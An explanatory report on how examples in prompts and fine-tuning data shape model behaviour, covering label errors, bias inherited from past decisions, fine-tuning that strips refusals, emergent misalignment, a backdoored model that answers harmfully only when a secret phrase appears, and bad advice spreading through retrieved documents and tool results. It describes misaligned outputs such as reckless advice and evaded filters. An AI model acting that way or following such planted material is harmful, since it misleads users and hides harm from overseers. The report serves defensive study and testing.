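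Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that models including Llama-2-70B learned swapped labels better than chance but stopped improving well short of their results on normal labels, even with a full context window. Models that simply added up evidence should have kept improving with every example. The researchers concluded that examples can't fully overcome some of what a model learned in training. However, those context windows were small by current standards, and Liu cites later work by Agarwal and colleagues in which many-shot prompting did overcome such biases.

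Yan, Ling and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of wrong answers in much longer prompts for *MIR-Bench*. They gave 15 models 64, 256 or 1,024 pairs of inputs and outputs, from which the models had to work out a hidden function and apply it to a new input. Between 1 in 64 and 3 in 4 of the outputs were wrong. The researchers describe the models as "quite robust" to these errors. The evidence-weighing account predicts this result, because scattered errors should largely cancel out among hundreds of examples. The result is less reassuring about errors that repeat, such as a bank's habit of filing complaints from one district as fraud.

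Bodner tested both kinds of error on models from 2026, including ones from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. For each new text, the method retrieved the 20 most similar stored examples and showed at most three per category, so the prompts were short. Bodner mislabelled part of the stored collection, either at random or with a plausible wrong label, taken from the three categories most similar to the right one. The table shows how many points of accuracy Jev lost.

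| Share of stored labels that are wrong | Random mistakes | Plausible mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | not reported | 1.8 |
| 30% | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 10.2 | 19.3 |

When 30% of the examples contained plausible mistakes, Jev did hardly better than with no examples. Six other models lost 12.6 points on average, and four of them did worse than without examples. Human mistakes are usually plausible, since staff are far more likely to confuse a failed top-up with a pending one than with a stolen card.

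Without examples in the prompt, Jev wrongly classified one test message from the bank's own dataset as "top up failed", with a probability of 68%. When the prompt included three similar messages with correct labels, it chose the right category at 99%. When the same three messages had wrong labels, it chose "pending top up" at 82%. Of 800 test messages, 55 followed this pattern, including this one.

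To separate the harm of losing a good example from that of gaining a bad one, Bodner also took prompts with three correct examples and either deleted or mislabelled some of them. Deleting examples lowered scores by 13.1 points less than mislabelling them. Mislabelling lowered scores by 13.2 points more when the wrong labels were all the same than when they differed. In a related test on easy messages, mislabelling one of three correct examples lowered scores by 2.9 points, mislabelling two by 11.4 and mislabelling all three by 38.2.

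Bodner built a simple formula to test whether adding up evidence could explain this. It combined Jev's preference without examples with a count of the examples for each option, weighted by similarity. The formula predicted that Jev would lose 11.7 points when the last correct example was deleted, fairly close to the measured 10.1. But it predicted only 6.7 of the 13.2 points that Jev lost when the errors agreed, so Jev gave repeated evidence more weight than simple addition would.

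An organisation can clean up its labels by checking them or by removing examples with doubtful ones. Checking a random tenth of the collection recovered 0.7 of the 7.0 points that Jev had lost. Checking the tenth that the search retrieved most often recovered 1.0. Recovering most of the loss therefore seems to require checking most of the labels. When staff can't decide whether a label is right, removing the example is safer than keeping it. Automatically removing examples whose labels differed from Jev's answers did not help.

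If the prompt included all 10,003 of the bank's messages, each category would have about 130 examples instead of three, so a single wrong label should matter less than it did to Jev. A systematic mistake would recur across many examples, so a longer prompt would not dilute it.

### Bias in past decisions

Social bias in the examples acts like a set of labels that are all wrong in the same way, except that the organisation considers them correct. In *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models*, Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues (2023) studied how examples affect the fairness of 12 models, including GPT-3.5, on three tasks: guessing a person's occupation from a biography, judging whether a tweet was happy or sad, and spotting offensive posts. The data included the gender of the people in the biographies, the dialect of the tweets (a proxy for race),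 and the race of the groups that the posts attacked.

The researchers measured fairness by comparing how often a model found the right answer for each group. If a clinic's tool waived 90% of the fees it should waive for one group and 75% for another, the gap would be 15 points and the fairness score would be 100 − 15 = 85. Adding ten random examples to a prompt improved overall performance about 70% of the time but made fairness worse about 60% of the time.

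The next table shows both scores for four of the models on the offensive-posts task.

| Model | Performance, no examples | Performance, 10 random examples | Fairness, no examples | Fairness, 10 random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-003 | 64.1 | 70.0 | 84.7 | 74.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.3 | 69.1 | 85.6 | 80.5 |
| Flan-UL2 | 60.9 | 68.4 | 71.0 | 83.8 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 63.4 | 59.9 | 93.5 | 71.1 |

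Aguirre and colleagues then tried to improve fairness by choosing examples in different ways: those most like the new text, the most varied ones, only those from the same demographic group, or equal numbers from each group. Choosing similar examples worked best on average but was still less fair than using no examples, and no method helped consistently. Llama 2 13B Chat scored 93.3 for fairness with examples from the same group and 49.2 with varied ones, yet across all the models and tasks, examples from the same group were the worst choice. These results suggest that equal representation can't be relied on to correct a biased file.

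A model can also score high on fairness and still be useless. One model scored 100 for fairness on the same task while performing worse than random guessing, because it did equally badly for every group. The clinic should look at both fairness and performance scores.

This study used models that are now outdated and ten examples that nobody had deliberately skewed, so it doesn't show what happens when a prompt contains 500 decisions from an office with a consistent bias. The evidence-weighing account and the fall in accuracy when errors agree both suggest that the bias would show more as the prompt grew, but neither is a test of social bias in a long prompt. An organisation that makes decisions about people should treat this as an open question and test its own tool.

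The manager can do this by changing one attribute at a time:

1. Take the held-back requests and make a second copy of each.
2. In the copy, change only the attribute under suspicion, such as the estate where the patient lives.
3. Run both versions in separate chats with the complete prompt, and count how often the decision changes.
4. Run some of the unchanged requests twice, to see how often the decision changes for no reason.

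The last step matters because models don't always give the same answer to the same request. In Bodner's checks, Jev, which only has to choose from a list, answered identical requests the same way between 96.8% and 100% of the time. Fifty pairs are also too few to rule out a moderate bias. If the attribute changed 5% of decisions, the manager would have about an 8% chance (0.95<sup>50</sup>) of seeing no change in any pair.

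Swapping the attribute finds only the bias that depends on that attribute. The use of dialect to stand in for race suggests that the model might respond instead to dialect, spelling or the name of a bus route, all of which remain when patients' names are removed from the file. The test also misses rules that are unfair even though they formally apply to everyone. If past decisions never accepted a cancelled bus as an excuse, both copies of a request would be refused, and such refusals would fall mostly on patients without cars.

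If a test shows bias, the manager can correct or remove the example decisions that caused it. Writing the fair rule into the instructions is quicker, but the instructions would then contradict the examples, and the manager would need to rerun the swap test to find out which the model follows.

### Fine-tuning on the same skewed data

The evidence on whether a biased file does more harm in training or in a prompt is indirect.

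Bornschein and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning on swapped labels. They report that a prompted model "struggles severely" with them, while a fine-tuned one does significantly better. Their experiment counted learning the swapped labels as success, but when labels are wrong by mistake, the same ability is a weakness, because a fine-tuned model will reproduce a consistent error more faithfully. The prompted model's tendency to follow the ordinary meaning of words gives it some protection. That protection is probably weaker for social bias, because refusing a patient from a poor estate doesn't contradict what the model has learned about language, as labeling a glowing review "negative" does.

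*The Gaps between Fine Tuning and In-context Learning in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing*, by Kaneko and colleagues, is about removing bias. Ghosh and colleagues list it among the studies in which prompting did better than fine-tuning, but they consider bias mitigation too narrow a setting to support a general conclusion. The clinic's question is also different, since a method that reduces a model's existing bias well may still pick up a new one from the examples.

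Aguirre and colleagues also tested fine-tuned models and found that prompted models tended to be fairer but much less accurate. On the offensive-posts task, the fairest prompted model scored about 25 points lower on performance than a small model fine-tuned with an added penalty for unequal treatment. Prompting can't use that penalty, which works by changing how training adjusts the weights. The penalty also requires training data that records each person's group, which a clinic may not have or may not be allowed to keep. The fine-tuned models learned from up to 180,000 examples, while the prompts contained ten, so the difference in accuracy is weak evidence about the methods themselves.

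Prompting can sometimes reduce a bias that a model learned through fine-tuning. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) studied cases where texts with one label happen to be longer than texts with the other. At the clinic, for example, patients whose fees the manager waived might have written longer explanations. Models with up to 8 billion weights picked up this pattern from examples in a prompt. In models that had learned it through fine-tuning, the researchers reduced the bias by putting suitable examples in the prompt, with no further training. An organisation with a skewed fine-tuned model could try this before paying to train a new one, if it knows what the skew is.

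## How harmful examples affect general behaviour

A file of unfair fee decisions makes a model's fee decisions unfair. Examples of plainly bad conduct can do wider damage, because a model that imitates them may also behave badly on unrelated questions. Suppose the bank gives a model old transcripts to teach it the advisers' writing style, and a few come from an adviser later dismissed for pushing customers into reckless investments. The model could pick up the recklessness along with the style, and give reckless advice to a customer who asks about moving abroad.

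Fine-tuning has caused this kind of damage in many models, and prompts in a few. The sixth premise mostly holds for an organisation that controls what goes into its prompts, because harm from a prompt is easier to find and remove than harm from training. But many more people can add text to a prompt than can train a model.

### Fine-tuning and refusals

Suppliers train their chat models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for malware. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that very little further training can undo this. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on ten harmful requests paired with answers that complied. Fine-tuning the OpenAI model cost less than $0.20. They then sent each model 330 other harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate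 the answers. The table shows the share of answers that got the worst rating before and after fine-tuning.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday requests with helpful answers. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions. Training on these datasets did less damage than training on the harmful examples, but a well-meaning customer could still end up with a much less safe model. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the same team, points out that the training never covered the tasks in the test.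 The training had apparently removed a restraint and exposed what the models could already do.

Those two models are long out of date, but training on harmless data still weakens refusals in newer ones. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained 138 versions of eight open chat models on five harmless datasets. In 84 versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

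The kind of data made a large difference. LoRA training on 1,600 Alpaca examples weakened refusals every time, typically by about 22 points. Training on school maths problems or medical exam questions mostly changed compliance by only a few points, although the maths problems raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. The bank's sorting task resembles the exam questions because every answer comes from a fixed list. Training a model on helpful replies to all kinds of customer questions would be more like training it on Alpaca, and probably riskier. Training runs with only a different random seed varied by as much as 26 points, so the bank would have to test refusals in every version it trained.

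The fine-tuned models could still recognise harmful requests. Cao and colleagues built a simple classifier that separated harmful from harmless requests using the original model's internal activations, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the classifier worked as well as before in all 138 versions. At the last token before the answer, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weaker refusals, compared with 87% in the others. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the route from recognising harm to refusing. It argues that this also explains why refusals can recover.

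Qi and colleagues studied only training, as did Cao and colleagues. It is an open question whether thousands of examples of compliance in a long prompt would weaken refusals in the same way. An organisation can check by sending the model some harmful requests with and without its examples.

### Bad behaviour on unrelated questions

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning on harmful examples can make a model give harmful answers to innocent questions. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers on other subjects. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means at odds with human values.

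The examples' context mattered as well as their content. When users in the training data asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class, the trained models behaved normally on the standard questions. Betley and colleagues suggested that providing insecure code for a lesson doesn't imply bad intentions, so these examples didn't train the models to have any.

A popular explanation was that training on bad conduct gives the model a generally evil character. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that it is ordinary generalisation, strongest on questions that the model represents as similar to its training data. They tested this in twelve combinations of model and harmful dataset:

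1. They ran the original model on the training prompts, recorded its internal numbers for each, and averaged them to find the centre of the training data.
2. They measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from that centre.
3. They fine-tuned the model on the harmful data and had GPT-5.4 score its answers to the test questions from 0 (harmless) to 100 (evil).

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models tended to give worse answers to questions that were closer to the training data. The correlation between a question's distance from that data and how bad the answer was averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance ranked the answers perfectly. In the original models, distance predicted almost nothing about the answers. The −0.73 figure uses whichever layer of each model predicted best, so it somewhat overstates the relationship,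 but the pattern held across many layers. A model's internal state before fine-tuning could also be used to predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

The format of the examples also affected misalignment, which fell by an average of 52.5% when Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice. They also found no single "evil" direction inside the models that could be removed to reduce misalignment in general. Removing the direction found in a model trained on bad medical advice cut that model's rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing one found in a model trained on insecure code instead raised it to 15.3%.

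Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cast doubt on how researchers measure the effect. They rescored the same answers with different judges and slightly different cut-offs, and the misaligned share ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd data, such as unpopular tastes in art and music, and about 5% of its coherent answers were judged misaligned. A result of a few per cent may therefore be weak evidence about the effect of harmful data in particular.

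Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, addressed some of these problems with a much larger test. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, on about 3,200 questions. For each behaviour, they calculated

shift = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

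so a rise from 20% to 60% gives a shift of 0.5. They left out questions from the same field as the training data, and trained matching models on good answers to the same prompts, which showed almost no shift.

The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear link to model size. Both extremes need caution because Ministral also became less capable, which may account for some of its bad answers, and Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design meant that the LoRA training reached fewer parts of it. The usual eight test questions also did not detect some of the damage. Models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to those questions, on average across the eight models, but showed a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

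A model fine-tuned on mostly good data can pass ordinary tests but still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembles the bad data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when they changed the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code also behaved well on the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it had to write them in a coding format.

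A bank's training file would probably look like these mixtures, with a few bad transcripts among many good ones. Testing the model only on general questions could therefore make it seem safer than it is. A better test would also include questions that resemble the bad transcripts in subject and layout. The work on distance also predicts the worst answers on such questions.

### The same bad advice as examples or as documents

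Emergent misalignment can also come from a prompt alone. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether the way the prompt presents the bad material matters. They put eight pieces of bad advice on either money or extreme sports into prompts for Gemini 3.1 Pro in two formats. In the first, each piece was the assistant's answer to a user's question, and the prompt ended with a new question. In the second, the same advice appeared word for word as extracts from documents to consult.

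The new questions came from a set of 64 on many subjects. For each kind of advice, the researchers repeated the test with ten different sets of eight pieces, which gave 640 answers per condition. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers, and incoherent ones didn't count as misaligned.

| Bad advice in the prompt | As the assistant's own answers | As documents | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky finance | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 |
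| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 |

The difference ranged from 11 to 44 points across all ten sets in both subjects. It hardly changed when the researchers kept only the 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, health or crime. One question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. When the advice was presented as its own past answers, the model told the person to cut off all contact with friends and family at home. When the same advice was presented as documents, it suggested learning some basic phrases and getting to know people.

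People who didn't know which condition each answer came from checked 320 of the answers and found nearly the same gap. In later experiments, the AI judge missed many misaligned answers that a human rater caught, so the figures from those experiments are probably too low.

An example differs from a document in that it has a question-and-answer layout and shows behaviour for the model to continue. Liu and colleagues separated these two features by presenting one set of financial advice in several other ways, with 128 answers for each.

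| How the prompt presented the advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as case reports | 0.8% |
| A log of an assistant's past answers | 3.9% |
| Examples, ending with a new question to answer | 37.5% |
| The log, plus an instruction to continue in the same way | 52.3% |
| Documents, plus the same instruction | 68.0% |

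The effect depended mainly on whether the prompt invited the model to keep behaving as the text did. The layout alone did almost nothing. When good advice of the same length replaced the bad advice, the instruction to continue produced no misaligned answers, so the harm required both bad content and an invitation to follow it. This resembles the finding about insecure code for a class, where a harmless reason for the code also kept the model from generalising to other bad behaviour.

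Many-shot prompting depends on the model treating the examples as something to imitate, whether they are a bank's sorted messages or a clinic's past decisions. The model can use fee tables and policies without imitating them. A bank would therefore take little risk by giving Gemini a dismissed adviser's transcripts as evidence in a complaint, but it should not include them among examples of how to write to customers.

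Most of the models tested showed no such effect. The table gives the results for financial advice.

| Model | As examples | As documents | Answers per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.6% | 0.6% | 640 |
| Grok 4.1 | 10.9% | 0% | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 128 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0% | 0% | 32 |

Examples of false beliefs, such as common myths, had a weaker effect than bad financial advice on Gemini and a slightly stronger one on Grok and Kimi. The last three models in the table gave no misaligned answers with these examples either. But 32 answers can rule out only a large effect, since a model that gave misaligned answers 3% of the time would still have about a 38% chance of giving none. Small open models from Alibaba and Mistral also showed no consistent difference between examples and documents, even with 128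 examples. Liu and colleagues did not test newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so an organisation that uses one of those can't assume it is safe or at risk.

### More examples, less harm

Gemini's rate of misaligned answers fell when its prompt contained more than eight examples of bad financial advice. About 40% of its coherent answers were misaligned with two, four or eight examples, compared with 27% with 16 and 8% with 64. If the model simply added up the evidence in its prompt, the rate should have risen with more examples.

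The evidence-weighing account can't easily explain this. Suppose the model starts with a 0.1% chance of following a "give reckless advice" rule, and two examples raise that to 40.6%, the rate Liu and colleagues measured. Each example must multiply the odds by about 26. Two more examples should raise the probability to 99.8%, but the measured rate stayed at about 40%. Even if this rough calculation overstates the increase, more evidence for a rule should never make the rule less likely, yet the measured rate fell from 16 examples onwards.

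Liu and colleagues report that refusals became more common in longer prompts. A possible explanation is that the examples push the model to imitate them, but a long run of reckless advice also makes it more obvious that something is wrong, which triggers the model's safety training. However, Liu and colleagues tested only one set of examples at each length, so the drop might have come from which examples they added or from the length of the prompt itself. For false beliefs, the rate rose from 3% with two examples to 17% with 16 and was still 13% with 64, so it did not decline steadily.

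An organisation testing its prompt can't assume that its own examples would produce the same decline. If five of the bank's 500 transcripts are reckless, that might be too few for Gemini to treat the prompt as suspicious, though the good transcripts would also steer it away from recklessness. Nobody has tested such a mixture in a long prompt. The decline is also unlikely to help the clinic, because an unfairly refused fee waiver would give the model no reason to treat the prompt as suspicious.

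Longer prompts are not always safer, since people have also used large numbers of harmful examples deliberately to weaken models' refusals.

### Telling the model what is evidence

A system message contains the developer's instructions, which the model should prioritise over text from users. Liu and colleagues tested whether a system message could protect Gemini from prompts that told it to imitate the bad advice. The prompts used either a direct instruction or a false claim of authority, each with both kinds of advice. Without a system message, between 40.0% and 56.2% of the answers were misaligned. With a system message that marked the material as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 answers was misaligned in any of the four combinations.

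The model could still use the marked text. In a separate check, it had to find a code that appeared only in that text, and it succeeded in all 64 attempts under each version of the protection.

Liu and colleagues do not present this as a general defence. The message labelled the text as evidence and also had the highest-priority position, so the experiment can't show which of these helped. They tested only Gemini, and they used fixed prompts, not ones that an attacker keeps adjusting to get around the message or spreads over a long conversation. Zero out of 105 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%.

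A system message that calls documents untrusted has almost no downside. It is less suitable for labelled examples, which have to guide the model's behaviour. Finding a code in a text differs from learning a bank's 77 categories from it, and the study did not test whether a model learns less from good examples when they are called untrusted. The safest approach is probably to mark everything as evidence except the examples that staff have chosen for the model to follow.

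### Prompts and fine-tuning compared

A fair comparison of the two methods would give the same model the same harmful examples, once in training and once in a prompt. An experiment by Li and colleagues on four open models comes closest. The models' answers scored an average of 27.7 out of 100 for evil after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 17.5 with eight examples of evil answers in the prompt. But the fine-tuning used thousands of coding tasks, while the examples in the prompt answered general questions, so the scores don't show which method does more harm.

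In the same experiment, only the fine-tuned models behaved worse on questions closer to the insecure code. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the two kinds of misalignment are different. But the examples in the prompt weren't about code, so there was little reason to expect their effect to be strongest on questions close to it. Measuring each question's distance from the examples in the prompt would be a better test.

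The methods can be compared more confidently on four practical points.

| | Harm from fine-tuning | Harm from a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Stays in the model wherever people use it | Lasts as long as the text is in the prompt |
| Visibility | Nobody can read it in the weights | The owner can read the text that caused it |
| Reversibility | Needs retraining, or a return to the original model | Needs the text removed and a new chat |
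| Who can cause it | People who can train the model or add to its training data | Anyone whose text reaches the prompt |

**Persistence.** Further training on good examples may not completely remove the harm from bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The model then behaved almost perfectly on the standard questions, but 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned when it had to use a coding format. If that rate applied to every answer, a bank that answers 30,000 questions a month would give about 120 misaligned answers. Harm from a prompt can also last a long time, because a shared project or stored prompt supplies the same bad examples to every new chat.

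Somebody who trains a model can deliberately hide the harm. Qi and colleagues made a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful requests in an ordinary test, but to 63.3% when the requests included a secret phrase. Checking the training data doesn't always reveal the problem either. OpenAI's filter at the time flagged none of their 100 openly harmful examples. Ten other examples, which had no harmful content, passed every filter they tried but removed the model's refusals almost as thoroughly.

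A prompt's owner can read its text, but the bank's sorted messages run to nearly 700 pages, and possibly nobody will read them.

An organisation that used LoRA can discard the added weights and get the original model back exactly, but it then loses everything the model learned about the task. Repairing the trained model is less reliable. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 examples of safe refusals with 100 harmful ones, 23.0% of answers got the worst rating, down from 91.8% with the harmful examples alone but still far above the original model's 1.8%.

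Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that the rapid repair of emergent misalignment depended largely on a difference in length between the good and bad training answers. They trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice, then reversed most of the damage with about 40 examples of good advice, which were much longer than the bad ones. The model stayed well behaved even when they tried to misalign it again. When they matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again. An organisation that relies on a quick repair should therefore test the model again after any later training.

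More people can add harmful material to a prompt than can fine-tune a model, because a prompt can include documents from colleagues, messages from customers and pages from the web. Fine-tuning requires access to a supplier's training service or to a model with open weights, although an outsider could also do damage by getting bad material into the training data. OpenAI's closure of its fine-tuning service will reduce the number of people who can retrain its models.

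The effect of an outsider's text depends on how the application presents it. Liu and colleagues built a collection of documents, half giving harmful advice and half giving good advice, and had a search system retrieve eight for each question about finance or sports. When the prompt presented the documents as evidence, Gemini gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the finance questions and 2.6% of the sports questions. When the prompt told Gemini to follow the documents' behaviour, the rates were 18.8% and 54.5%. Bad behaviour spread much less to general questions outside the documents' subjects. It reached 4.5% of coherent answers with the finance documents, which was not a statistically significant increase.

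Models also differ in how much outside text affects their behaviour. In another test, the bad advice appeared either as the assistant's earlier answers or as results from a software tool, and the prompt asked the model to continue in the same way. About half of Gemini's answers were misaligned in each case. Grok followed the bad advice 19% to 35% of the time when it appeared as the assistant's answers, but no more than 2% of the time when it appeared as tool results. A bank that lets a model search the web can't count on the model to treat search results differently from examples, so its developers have to keep the two separate and label the search results as evidence.
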